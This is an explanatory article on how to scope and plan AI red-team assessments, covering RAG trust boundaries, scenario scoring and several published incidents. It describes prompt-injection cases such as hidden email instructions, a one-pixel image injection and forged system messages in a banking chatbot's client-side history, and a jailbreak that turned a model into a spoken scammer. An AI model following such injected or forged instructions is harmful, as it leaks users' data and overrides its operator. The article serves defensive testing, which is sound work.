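# What an AI red-team assessment should cover beyond prompt injection

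## What does an AI red-team assessment test, and why is the prompt only part of it?

An AI red-team assessment is an authorised, time-limited exercise in which testers imitate attackers against an AI system and report what they achieved. Companies commission one to find weaknesses before attackers do. Most of these systems are products built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. In many assessments, testers do little more than type prompts into a chat window and record the responses. But the deployed product also includes a web application, databases, document stores, credentials and logs, and an attacker can start with any of them.

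### From question to answer

McKinsey runs an internal assistant, Lilli, that consultants can ask what the firm already knows about a market. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, explained how it works to The Stack, a technology news site, in early 2025.

The consultant's browser sends the question as a request to an endpoint, an address where the application's server accepts a particular kind of request. The request carries a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a session cookie, an access token, or an API key (a secret string that identifies one program to another). When the request reaches the server, it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The user controls everything the browser sends, including fields that never appear on the screen.

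The server next looks for documents. Lilli uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store, called the retrieval corpus or knowledge base, for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Software has already split the documents into passages, or chunks, and computed an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A vector database stores these embeddings. The server computes an embedding of the question and fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Lilli adds a keyword search, then a re-ranker (a second model, from the company Cohere, that reorders the results by relevance) and a filter of McKinsey's own. There are trust boundaries on both sides of the corpus, because anyone who can write to it can get text to the model, and anyone who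 can ask questions can extract text from it. The search therefore has to check what the consultant asking is allowed to read.

The application then assembles the prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the assistant on how to behave and what to refuse), the conversation so far, the retrieved chunks and the question. These parts come from sources with very different levels of authority, but the model receives them as one run of text. If another company hosts the model, that text also leaves the firm.

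The model writes an answer, and Lilli attaches citations. Many products also let the model call tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email or change a record. A tool typically runs under a service account, an identity for software rather than for a person, with its own credentials and permissions. If that account can open every customer's record, anyone who can steer the model may be able to as well. The step from model output to tool call is therefore a trust boundary, and mistakes there often do the most damage. Finally, the application logs the question, the chunks and the tool calls. An outsider's text crosses another trust boundary when staff and other programs read those logs later.

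### Red teams, penetration tests and benchmarks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer systems in the 1980s. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), the defining feature of a red team is still that it imitates an adversary, copying the goals, resources and methods of a plausible attacker. A penetration test is narrower, in that its testers search an agreed set of components for exploitable flaws and list what they find. A red team starts from a goal, such as reading the files of a pending merger, takes any permitted route to it, and often checks along the way whether the defenders notice.

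*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, reports that organisations use "AI red teaming" for anything from security assessments with penetration testing to evaluations of the generative features alone. Buyers should therefore not rely on the label, because the scope determines what they get. The scope is the written statement of which components, attackers, starting positions and goals an assessment includes and excludes. The rules of engagement add the agreed limits on what testers may touch, when they must stop and whom they must tell.

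Within those limits, the team works from risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, where in the system, and with what damage. It turns a risk scenario into an attack scenario, or test plan, by specifying the attacker, entry point, steps and goal. In an assumed breach, the team starts with access inside the system, such as an engineer's account, and tests what an attacker could do with it. Where real data are too sensitive to touch, the team can plant a canary, which is a fake record, document or credential with no legitimate use, so any use of it reveals an intruder or a leak.

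A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that evaluators run against a model and score. For attacks, the score is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues grant that benchmarks make it easy to compare many models on the same data. But they object that a benchmark measures kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can look for new ones and fit its attacks to the setting where the product will be used. A model would get the same benchmark score whether a product used it to help with short stories or to summarise patient records.

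Microsoft's red team, formed in 2018, has changed its work as the products changed. At first it tested mainly for ordinary software vulnerabilities and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, developers began connecting language models to databases, tools and outside sources. By October 2024 the team had conducted over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from these operations that an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and that a team that ignores the input filters, databases and cloud resources around the model will probably miss weaknesses that a real attacker would use.

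### Why prompt injection still belongs in scope

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the product. In the indirect form, the text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads, often for another user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and when the victim makes an ordinary request for a summary, the assistant outputs a malicious link.

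Testing for prompt injection remains necessary because nobody has a complete fix. Developers can clean up inputs and train models to rank the operator's instructions above retrieved text, but these measures only reduce the risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output at all, and that a model given private information may reveal it. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, still lists prompt injection among the foremost attack vectors in the firm's 2025 assessments. In one assessment, Mandiant's testers embedded instructions in an image that the application displayed at one pixel by one pixel. No user could have seen the text, but the model processed it and the injection succeeded.

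Testing by conversation can also expose faults deep inside a product. For *Securing AI agents* (2026), the consultancy Milliman built a travel assistant for Cornwall and let the security company DeepKeep attack it through its public endpoint, without access to the code. Milliman reports that DeepKeep got the assistant to disclose a database query, insert fake records and add a column to the table of hotels. The assistant's permissions were at fault as much as its handling of prompts. A travel assistant doesn't need permission to change a table's structure, and a review of its service account would have found that fault without any prompts.

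In a more elaborate attack, the injection is one of several steps. One Microsoft team began by injecting prompts in languages with little training text, which revealed the names of internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the model generate a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. The attack relied on both the injections and a surrounding system that would run the code.

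### Weaknesses outside the model

Some attacks on AI products hardly involve the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could upload a specially crafted file that made the server send requests to internal resources outsiders should not be able to reach, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The developers fixed the flaw by updating the library and isolating it from the network.

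Mandiant found similar flaws in 2025. In several products, a chatbot function such as order-number lookup was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which the database executes an attacker's input as part of a command in SQL, the language most business databases use. The testers used this flaw to retrieve order records. Elsewhere, a request-forgery flaw in a tool gave them an API key that the agent used to query sensitive service tickets. In another assessment, the chatbot handled a malicious script harmlessly in conversation, but when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, the system loaded the same script into a browser running in the background. That gave them access to other cloud resources, which illustrates why the log counts as a trust boundary.

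Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe a Mandiant assessment of a pre-launch banking chatbot that had both conventional and AI-specific weaknesses. The testers found an exposed endpoint that allowed SQL injection, which they used to gain remote control of the database server. They also found a weakness in how the application handled conversation history. A language model does not retain messages between requests, so the application has to supply the earlier ones each time. This application accepted them from the user's side as JSON, a plain text format that anyone can edit. The testers intercepted the history and inserted fake "system" messages, the kind that carry the operator's instructions. The model treated the forged history as real and bypassed its original instructions, and the testers were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts.

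A tester confined to the chat window could have claimed to be the operator, but could not have forged a message with the operator's label. Daniels and Muneer recommend that the application drop any system message that arrives from the user interface, and sign the history with a keyed checksum so that the server can detect edits. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the history since the server signed it, but an injection that a user typed into the chat would carry a valid signature too. Their account is brief, and Mandiant sells such assessments. They do not report how many attempts were made or whether forging the history required control of the database.

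### The McKinsey case

On 9 March 2026, the start-up CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which describes how it used an autonomous software agent to test the assistant Lilli. McKinsey had not commissioned the test, so it was not strictly a red-team assessment. CodeWall relied on McKinsey's public policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but it is unconfirmed whether that policy covered Lilli's production system.

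According to CodeWall, the agent found Lilli's technical documentation open to the public, with over 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 wrote users' search queries to a database. Its developers had taken the usual precaution against SQL injection for the values in each request, so the database treated them strictly as data. But they had put the field names directly into the SQL command. The agent noticed those names in database error messages, adjusted its input over fifteen rounds and began to receive live data. CodeWall claims the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours.

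The same database held Lilli's system prompts. According to CodeWall, an attacker with write access could have changed the instructions behind Lilli's answers to every consultant without typing anything into the chat. CodeWall does not claim to have done this.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) confirmed much less. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey disputed one point.

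| Point | CodeWall's claim | Public confirmation or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | SQL injection through an endpoint without login | McKinsey confirms "a vulnerability" and a fix within hours, without naming the type |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, accessible in plain text | McKinsey gives no figure and reports no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data |
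| Files | 728,000, with sensitive file names | The source in the Financial Times says the files themselves sat elsewhere and were "never at risk" |
| Retrieval corpus | 3.68 million document chunks | None |
| System prompts | 95 configurations exposed, prompts open to rewriting | None |

An outside commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), distinguishes between data an intruder could reach, data they opened and data they took. CodeWall's figures mostly concern reach and McKinsey's denial concerns access, so both may be true. The commentary also notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof. It calls the claim that a rewritten prompt leaves no trace in the logs too absolute, since a database with audit logging may record the change. CodeWall sells automated testing and has an interest in reporting a large number. However, its founder, Paul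 Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. McKinsey's comment to the same site does not address this.

Later accounts have exaggerated CodeWall's claims. CodeWall claimed access to 57,000 user accounts, but Milliman wrote in August that the agent had extracted the credentials of 57,000 users. It is safe to say only that an outsider found a real vulnerability in a widely used AI tool and that McKinsey fixed it quickly. If CodeWall correctly describes how the agent got in, testing in the chat window would not have found the vulnerability.

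### The criticism of model-only testing, and its limits

Two papers from 2025 had already argued that AI red teams look in the wrong place, or at least in too few places. In July, Majumdar and colleagues argued that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teams involved from the first idea for a system, when someone should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, until its retirement, when old data stores still hold private records. That is far more work than any time-limited assessment can cover, but the useful point for a buyer is that a fault may enter at a stage that a test of the finished model cannot examine.

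Sinha and colleagues, writing in September, compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the older, cybersecurity kind. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning with the client, scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on ordinary software. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. The divide is probably sharper in the literature than in practice, because published papers are an imperfect guide to commercial work and the Microsoft and Mandiant teams plainly do both kinds of red teaming.

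They also criticize how researchers handle threat models, the explicit assumptions about who would attack, by what means and for what purpose. Much research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), they argue, pursues small gains in attack success rate without asking whether the attacker could find the same content through a web search. Companies make a similar mistake. Mandiant describes a client whose leaders worried about theft of their model and poisoning of its training data, although the application called another company's model and the client had neither a model to steal nor training data to poison. In another case Mandiant found a more ordinary problem, an application that stored chatbot conversations in the browser history, where someone with access to the user's machine could steal or alter them.

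Model-level testing is still useful, above all for whoever trains the model. A weakness in a model can recur in many of the products that use it, and a developer who publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) cannot recall them to fix it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft ran repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models to make them harder to break across a wide range of harms. In another test, the team found that a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the same instructions were overlaid on an image. The remedy lay in the model's safety training, since the failure involved no database or service account. Automated tools can also repeat an attack many times against a model to estimate how often it works, which matters because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

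Some researchers go further and argue that AI systems differ in kind from other software, so their flaws need separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route and ignore the distinction. That is right about attackers but less convincing about repairs, as they concede. A small code change fixes many software flaws, whereas researchers have studied images that fool classifiers for over a decade with little progress. Majumdar and colleagues also admit that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems.

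How best to divide the testing depends on who can fix what. A developer that trains a model can act directly on model-level findings. A company that uses a model through an API can use model-level tests to choose between suppliers, but it usually cannot retrain the model, so it has to contain the remaining flaws with its own filters, permissions and tool design.

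## How do red teams and developers turn a system diagram into attack scenarios?

A system diagram shows the parts of a product and the data that passes between them, but not who might attack it or how. Developers know what each part of their product can do, and red teamers know how attackers have broken into similar products, so it works best for the two groups to write the scenarios together. The assessment will probably not test anything they leave out.

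### An example assistant

An invented company has 2,000 staff, all of whom can use an internal assistant built on RAG. The corpus holds 50,000 documents, split into 400,000 passages. Staff ask 10,000 questions a day, and the search retrieves five passages for each, so the assistant sends 50,000 passages a day through an API to another company's commercial model.

The documents come from the company wiki, which any employee can edit, and from department folders, which hold restricted material such as salaries and contracts. Every night an ingestion job copies new and changed documents into the corpus. The job has to index everything, so it runs under a service account that can read everything. When someone asks a question, the search code filters out passages from documents that person isn't allowed to open.

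The assistant also has a ticketing tool that lets it open, read and update IT support tickets under a second service account. The application logs each question, the passages retrieved and any tool calls. The security team receives alerts from the company's cloud accounts, but nobody reads the assistant's logs unless there is a complaint.

### The planning session

Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) explains how to plan an assessment in its fifteen-step *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). In step 6 the participants write risk scenarios, and in step 7 the attackers among them turn those into attack scenarios. The institute also tried the method on a working RAG chatbot and published the resulting documents, so outsiders can check what it found and missed.

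Step 6 involves the red team's attack planners, the managers who develop and run the system, data scientists, experts in the relevant business, and staff from information systems, information security and risk management. For a medical product, the business experts might be doctors, pharmacists or lawyers who know medical law. The trial's final report, published in Japanese as part of AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), assigns thirteen people to this step, five of them attack planners. A smaller company can manage with fewer. For the example assistant, the red team would most need the developer who wrote the search code, the engineer who administers the cloud accounts, someone who knows what is in the restricted folders, and whoever would receive an alert.

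The developers bring diagrams of the system and its network, and explain where the model's inputs come from and where its outputs go. A malicious answer may do little harm if only a person reads it, but could damage the whole system if another program executes it. AISI Japan, in an annex to the guide, adds to this list the system prompt, the API settings, the plugins and libraries, the kinds of data involved, and existing defences such as filters on the model's input and output. The red team should also ask whether the company trains the model on users' conversations, and whether another organisation has already red-teamed any part of the system.

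That list omits who can write to each document source and what each service account can do. The example assistant's developers should bring both facts anyway, because without them the red team might never learn that every employee can add text to the corpus or that the ingestion account can read every salary document.

The attack planners bring knowledge of attack methods, real incidents and defences. AISI Japan also wants them to be independent of the managers whose system they are testing, which is sensible because a manager with a release deadline has reasons to avoid some subjects. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's AI red team reviews current research and reports from the company's threat-intelligence teams to separate attacks that are practical now from those that are still theoretical.

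The guide also sets an order for the discussion. Suppose the model writes operating-system commands that another program runs. An attack planner raises this as a concern and explains how a malicious prompt could insert an attacker's command. Data scientists and security staff then judge how feasible the attack is and how far the damage could spread, which here might mean destroying the entire system. Managers and the risk department translate the damage into business terms, such as lost sales, a falling share price or a shareholder lawsuit. Participants also describe the likely users, both as attackers with particular skills and motives and as victims. They can return to an earlier stage whenever someone has a new idea.

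AISI Japan says that white-box testing, in which the red team knows the design, can check more of the defences than black-box testing, in which the team is told nothing. It accepts, however, that black-box testing comes closest to an outside attacker's position. Sharing the design also saves time. A real attacker can spend months working out a system's layout, and an employee may already know it, but a red team with three weeks would spend much of that time on reconnaissance. The choice can differ by component. In the example assistant, the supplier's model has to remain a black box, but the company wrote the search code and can show it to the testers.

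### Three starting points

Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team recommend first listing the impacts that could occur in the real world, then working backwards to the paths an adversary could take to cause them. In their experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques. Testers can narrow the list by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that cannot decode base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits, does not need testing with instructions hidden in base64.

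They describe each attack under five headings, which they call an ontology:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the team imitates. This can be a scammer, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the broad stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the exact steps that reproduce it.
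- **Weakness:** the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

In one operation, the team tested whether a language model could run a spoken scam from start to finish. The system was the model and the actor was a scammer. The procedure was to assure the model that nobody would be harmed, describe persuasion tactics to it, and connect it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The weakness was insufficient safety training. The impact would be a victim who lost money or had their identity stolen. Recording the weakness and the impact separately helps because a single attack may exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, and one weakness may need more than one repair.

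Fabian and Rosenblatt describe how Google's AI red team first defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and only then considers targets and steps. Possible attackers range from government hackers and criminal groups to activists and malicious insiders. Some of the team's attacks require access to an internal system or to the pipelines that feed a model. In those cases, Google's traditional red team may break in first to give the AI specialists the access they need.

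AISI Japan starts with the system diagram, on which participants mark the information they need to protect and the parts that worry them (step 6). In step 7, the attack planners classify each component as commercial, open-source or built in-house, which largely determines how much of it they can inspect. They then decide whether to attack the live system or a test copy, and list the points from which an attacker could reach it. Finally, for each risk scenario, they ask whether malicious input can get past the checks in front of the model or into the documents it uses, whether the model will then produce malicious output, and whether that output will get past the checks behind the model and do damage.

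A South Korean government guide from July 2026 defines its targets across four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). Sorting components into layers is another way to notice overlooked ones.

Where a team starts affects which attacks it thinks of. Suppose the company with the example assistant worries most about its salary files. Working backwards from a leak, as Microsoft recommends, should turn up several routes: questions to the assistant, the ingestion account, the original folders and the logs. With Google's approach, the route depends on the attacker. A criminal with an engineer's password would probably ignore the chat window, while a curious colleague might use only that. The Japanese questions are about text going into the model and out again, so they lead most easily to attacks by prompt or document.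 The guide names developers, privileged administrators and outsiders who have broken through the firewall as possible attackers, but a planner could answer its three questions without thinking of them.

A team can combine the three approaches by starting with the impacts, choosing an insider and an outsider who might want to cause each one, and then checking the diagram for parts that no scenario covers.

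### What the Japanese trial tested and dropped

AISI Japan's trial chatbot served a company's own employees, who used it for security work, and this affected what counted as harm. The chatbot was supposed to explain hacking methods when the work required it, but not to produce pornography or help with chemical or nuclear weapons. Fairness mattered less than it would in a public product because no customer received the answers directly.

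The participants wrote seven risk scenarios and scored each from 1 to 3 for feasibility and from 1 to 3 for impact. An attack gets 3 for feasibility if it works with common tools and no special knowledge, and 1 if it needs advanced expertise or special privileges. A direct leak of confidential information or a complete shutdown gets 3 for impact, and a minor fault that normal operations can handle gets 1. The two numbers are then added. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium and 2 is low. These are the ratings in the worksheet that AISI Japan published:

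| Risk scenario | Impact | Feasibility | Overall rating recorded | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1: a malicious prompt gets around the system's intended behaviour | High | High | High | Yes |
| R-2: false data in the knowledge base distort the answers | High | Medium | High | Yes |
| R-3: a flood of demanding requests stops the service | High | Medium to high | High | Yes |
| R-4: manipulated input produces harmful content | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes |
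| R-5: access rights to the model and to the documents do not match | High | Low | Medium to low | No |
| R-6: an administrator uploads a document that users should not see | High | High | High | Yes |
| R-7: garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |

Dropping R-5 seems inconsistent with the scoring. The participants first rated its feasibility medium to high, then cut it to low because the chatbot's environment did not manage access rights. But the published matrix adds impact and feasibility, so R-5's scores of 3 and 1 total 4, which is medium, and a note in the worksheet calls for testing everything rated medium or above. The participants may have meant to multiply the scores, since the column heading has a multiplication sign. That would put R-5 at 3, below R-7 at 4 (2 × 2). Under the guide, the leader of the red team makes the final decision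 and was free to drop R-5 whatever its total.

R-5 scored low because nothing manages access rights, so there is no mismatch to exploit. But without that control, any user may be able to read any document. R-6 covered part of that problem. For the trial, the team assumed that somebody had misfiled a confidential document, and three attack procedures got the chatbot to reveal that such documents existed or what they contained. AISI Japan proposes fixing this by adding permission checks and grading access by a document's confidentiality. Once a company does so, its access rights can be mismatched, and its next assessment should include R-5 again.

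The planners wrote three attack scenarios for each risk scenario, one for each of the guide's questions, for a total of 21. The three for R-2 were to get false data past the input checks and into the knowledge base, to make the model prioritize that data, and to get the resulting falsehood past the output filter. From the 21 scenarios they wrote 70 step-by-step procedures, and they had 61 left after dropping R-5. They adapted another 12 during the attack and devised 27 new ones.

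Seven procedures succeeded or may have succeeded: four of the original 61, one of the 12 and two of the 27. Those rates are all between 6 and 9 per cent, and the numbers are too small to rank them. The improvised attacks were still useful, because one of the two new successes may have extracted the system prompt, and no procedure in the written plan had exposed that weakness.

The team had also run about 10,000 ready-made attack prompts against the model alone to learn which techniques worked on it. Ready-made prompts save time, but they cannot include questions about a particular company's misfiled documents. The trial does not show which kind of testing finds more. AISI Japan cautions that the team did not always confirm that an attack had worked, and does not claim that the procedures were complete. Because the team set up both the misfiled document and the poisoned one, the results cannot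 show how often either would occur in practice.

None of the seven scenarios starts with an engineer's stolen credentials. Most of the attackers in the worksheet are employees who use the chatbot, such as disgruntled staff, managers curious about other departments, and people with permission to register documents. System administrators appear in R-6, where someone uploads the wrong file by mistake. The expected damage to systems is limited to the chatbot and its knowledge base. An intruder with an engineer's account might change the search code or read everyone's questions in the logs, but the worksheet includes neither attack. Such a scenario would have scored only 1 for feasibility because it requires special privileges.

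Testing also changed the ratings: the feasibility of malicious prompts was high before the trial, but afterwards the team rated the feasibility of prompt injection low and the overall risk medium. AISI Japan notes that employees reviewed the chatbot's text before any customer saw it, and that no other system acted on the output. A change to the product could remove both protections. For example, if a server administrator fed the output into an automated script, an injected command might delete data. The example assistant is already closer to that situation because its model can update tickets.

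Version 1.10 of the guide, dated March 2025, includes the trial. It is the newest version AISI Japan lists on the guide's web page, though the institute says it will revise the guide further.

### Catalogues of known techniques

Once a team has a draft, it can compare it with published lists of attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two of the best known. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, including stealing credentials and copying data out of a network. ATLAS covers attacks on AI, such as inputs that cause a model to misclassify them, prompt injection and denial of service. Bullwinkel and colleagues map their operations to both whenever they can.

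Each technique in ATLAS has an ID. Microsoft's attack with instructions overlaid on an image combines AML.T0040, access to a model through its API, with AML.T0051, prompt injection. The spoken scam also starts with AML.T0040, then uses AML.T0054, a jailbreak. Two red teams can use these IDs to see that they have used the same method, even if they describe it differently.

ATLAS also works as a checklist. For each technique, the red team and the developers can ask whether an attacker could use it against the assistant and, if so, which scenario covers it. If no scenario covers a plausible technique, they need to add one or give a reason for leaving it out. Doing the same with ATT&CK would quickly reveal that a plan had no scenario involving stolen credentials. For a shorter list, AISI Japan recommends the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes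 guidance on software security. The list ranks ten broad types of vulnerability across the whole application.

A completed checklist can still be misleading, because a technique is only one part of a scenario. A tester could tick off prompt injection after typing one malicious request into the chat, without trying the same instruction in a wiki page. The image attack and the scam use the same technique but harm different people. Catalogues also list only attacks that somebody has reported. It is therefore better for participants to write their own scenarios before consulting the catalogues.

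### Four scenarios for the example assistant

The following scenarios use the Japanese scale. The scores are judgements about an invented company, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

**Stolen engineer account.** An outside criminal steals the login of an engineer who maintains the assistant. The criminal finds the ingestion job's credential in the cloud console and uses it to copy the restricted folders. The red team succeeds if it retrieves a canary document from the salary folder. That would be a direct leak of confidential information, so the impact is 3. The company requires engineers to log in with a physical security key, which makes a working login hard to steal, so feasibility is 1.

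**Poisoned document.** An employee adds a wiki page that gives a false phone number for the IT helpdesk, and the ingestion job copies it into the corpus overnight. The red team succeeds if a second test account asks an ordinary question about a forgotten password and receives the false number. The planted text has to rank among the five retrieved passages, which takes a basic understanding of the search, so feasibility is 2. Only people who ask about that subject would see the number, so impact is also 2.

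**Data extraction.** An employee with no access to the salary folder asks the assistant questions designed to retrieve the folder's contents. The search code should drop those passages, so the attacker has to find a gap, such as a document with an outdated list of permitted readers. The red team succeeds if any text from a restricted canary reaches its test account. Impact is 3 and feasibility is 2.

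**Unnoticed copying.** An employee who is about to leave collects documents they are allowed to read. A simple script asks the assistant 200 questions a day for 20 working days. At five passages per question, it gathers at most 20,000 passages, or 5 per cent of the corpus. The script adds only 2 per cent to the assistant's daily traffic, although it asks 40 times as many questions as the average employee. The red team succeeds if it finishes before anyone challenges the activity. Feasibility is 3 because the script needs no special knowledge or access. The impact of a partial leak is 2.

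| Attack scenario | Impact | Feasibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Unnoticed copying | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Poisoned document | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stolen engineer account | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Adding the scores produces two tied pairs of scenarios. Multiplying them breaks the tie in the lower pair and ranks the stolen account last. Neither calculation is more correct, because 1, 2 and 3 are only labels for low, medium and high, and nobody has measured whether a high impact is three times as bad as a low one. AISI Japan describes its own calculation as an example that organisations may replace. The totals can help a team choose where to begin, but a difference of one point is a poor reason to drop a scenario.

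### Changing one assumption

Suppose the cloud engineer mentions that one old administrator account still accepts an ordinary password, and that employees have reused passwords that later leaked from other websites. An attacker could try those passwords with common tools. Feasibility rises from 1 to 3, and the stolen-account scenario moves from the bottom of the table to the top, with a sum of 6 and a product of 9, even though the assistant itself has not changed. If the engineer had missed the meeting, the company might have spent its whole budget on the other three scenarios.

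Other facts from the developers would have similar effects:

- If a second employee had to approve every wiki edit, the feasibility of the poisoned document would fall to 1 and its sum to 3.
- If the ticketing tool's account could approve requests for access as well as update tickets, a planted instruction might give an attacker new permissions. The impact of the poisoned document would rise to 3 and its sum to 5, level with data extraction.
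- If the company kept confidential documents out of the corpus, data extraction would expose only ordinary material. Its impact would fall to 1 and its sum to 3. The stolen account would be as dangerous as before, unless somebody also removed the ingestion account's permission to read the restricted folders.

A company can also commission an assumed breach that starts with an engineer's account already stolen. The remaining steps may then need only known techniques, which would again score 3 for feasibility. But this 3 leaves out how likely the theft is, while the data extraction score includes the difficulty of finding a gap in the permissions. Ranking the two together would favour the stolen-account scenario because the test skips its hardest step, so a planner should record both figures for that scenario: 4 with the theft included and 6 without it.

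The participants should write down the assumption behind each score and who supplied it. If nobody knows the answer, they can record a range. For example, if the cloud engineer were unsure about the old administrator account, the stolen account would score from 4 to 6. Checking the login settings would resolve the uncertainty with far less effort than an attack. The attack planners then choose scenarios based on the time and money available. AISI Japan advises them to report a high-risk scenario even if they decide not to carry it out for social or other reasons.

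## What could an attacker do with an engineer's credentials?

An attacker who steals an engineer's credentials may be able to read an AI product's documents, rewrite its instructions and run up its bills without ever prompting the model. How far they get depends on what other credentials they can reach from there. Van Tuyl (2026) describes the usual sequence in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*: the attacker takes over an identity, finds out what it can access, steals a token or session there, and uses that to enter the next system. He says that most of what he finds in AI deployments is old mistakes, such as tokens with more access than the product needs. He gives no figures, however, and he works for SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping these attack paths.

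### The credentials around an AI product

An assistant needs a credential for every system it connects to, and its developers need others to build and run it. Many of the assistant's connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account on another service without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, which usually expires soon, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

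| Credential | What it typically opens |
|---|---|
| Developer's login or browser session | Source code, the cloud console, administration pages, and any documents the developer may read |
| Source-repository token | The code, any secrets left in it, and sometimes the right to change it |
| Build secrets | The systems that release new versions, and through them the search code, the system prompt or the model files |
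| Cloud role or service account | Stored documents, model files and logs, to read or to change |
| Model API key | The supplier's model, at the company's expense, and with some suppliers any files the company has uploaded |
| Vector-database key | Passages and embeddings, to read, add, change or delete |
| OAuth tokens held by the assistant | The email, calendars, customer records or staff directories that users have connected |

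Build secrets are easy to overlook because people don't use them day to day. They belong to the build system, which tests and releases code automatically. Someone who can edit the build system's instructions can often make it send those secrets elsewhere.

An attacker with a vector-database key may be able to reconstruct some of the original text, even if the database stores only embeddings. If the key allows write access, they can also plant a passage that the assistant will use in its answers. A program can't tap a physical security key to confirm a login, so anyone with a copy of its credential can often use it from anywhere.

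### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to other services, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. In 2025 an attacker stole the tokens that authorized those connections.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises a Mandiant investigation that dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. The attacker used GitHub personal access tokens to look around and list secrets. These tokens let a program act as a particular user of GitHub, a code-hosting site. Between March and June, the attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' systems.

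It is still unclear how the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and the AWS account. In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained the GitHub access. Mandiant mentioned the personal access tokens in a later summary but didn't say who lost them or how. The attacker also stole secrets from environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. The attacker may have used those secrets to get into the AWS account, but Mandiant didn't confirm this in its summary.

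*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker then exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker searched this data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores business data, apparently to use them in further break-ins. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a small number of Google accounts.

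One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline to the second. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, and spent parts of the next few days counting records and checking how much data they could request. On 17 August they copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

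Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number probably lies between the two, because the first figure includes companies that may have lost nothing, and any affected companies that kept quiet are missing from the second.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare heard of the problem three days later, almost a week after the export. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It also stopped using personal access tokens to access its GitHub repositories. None of these accounts mentions an attack on Drift's model.

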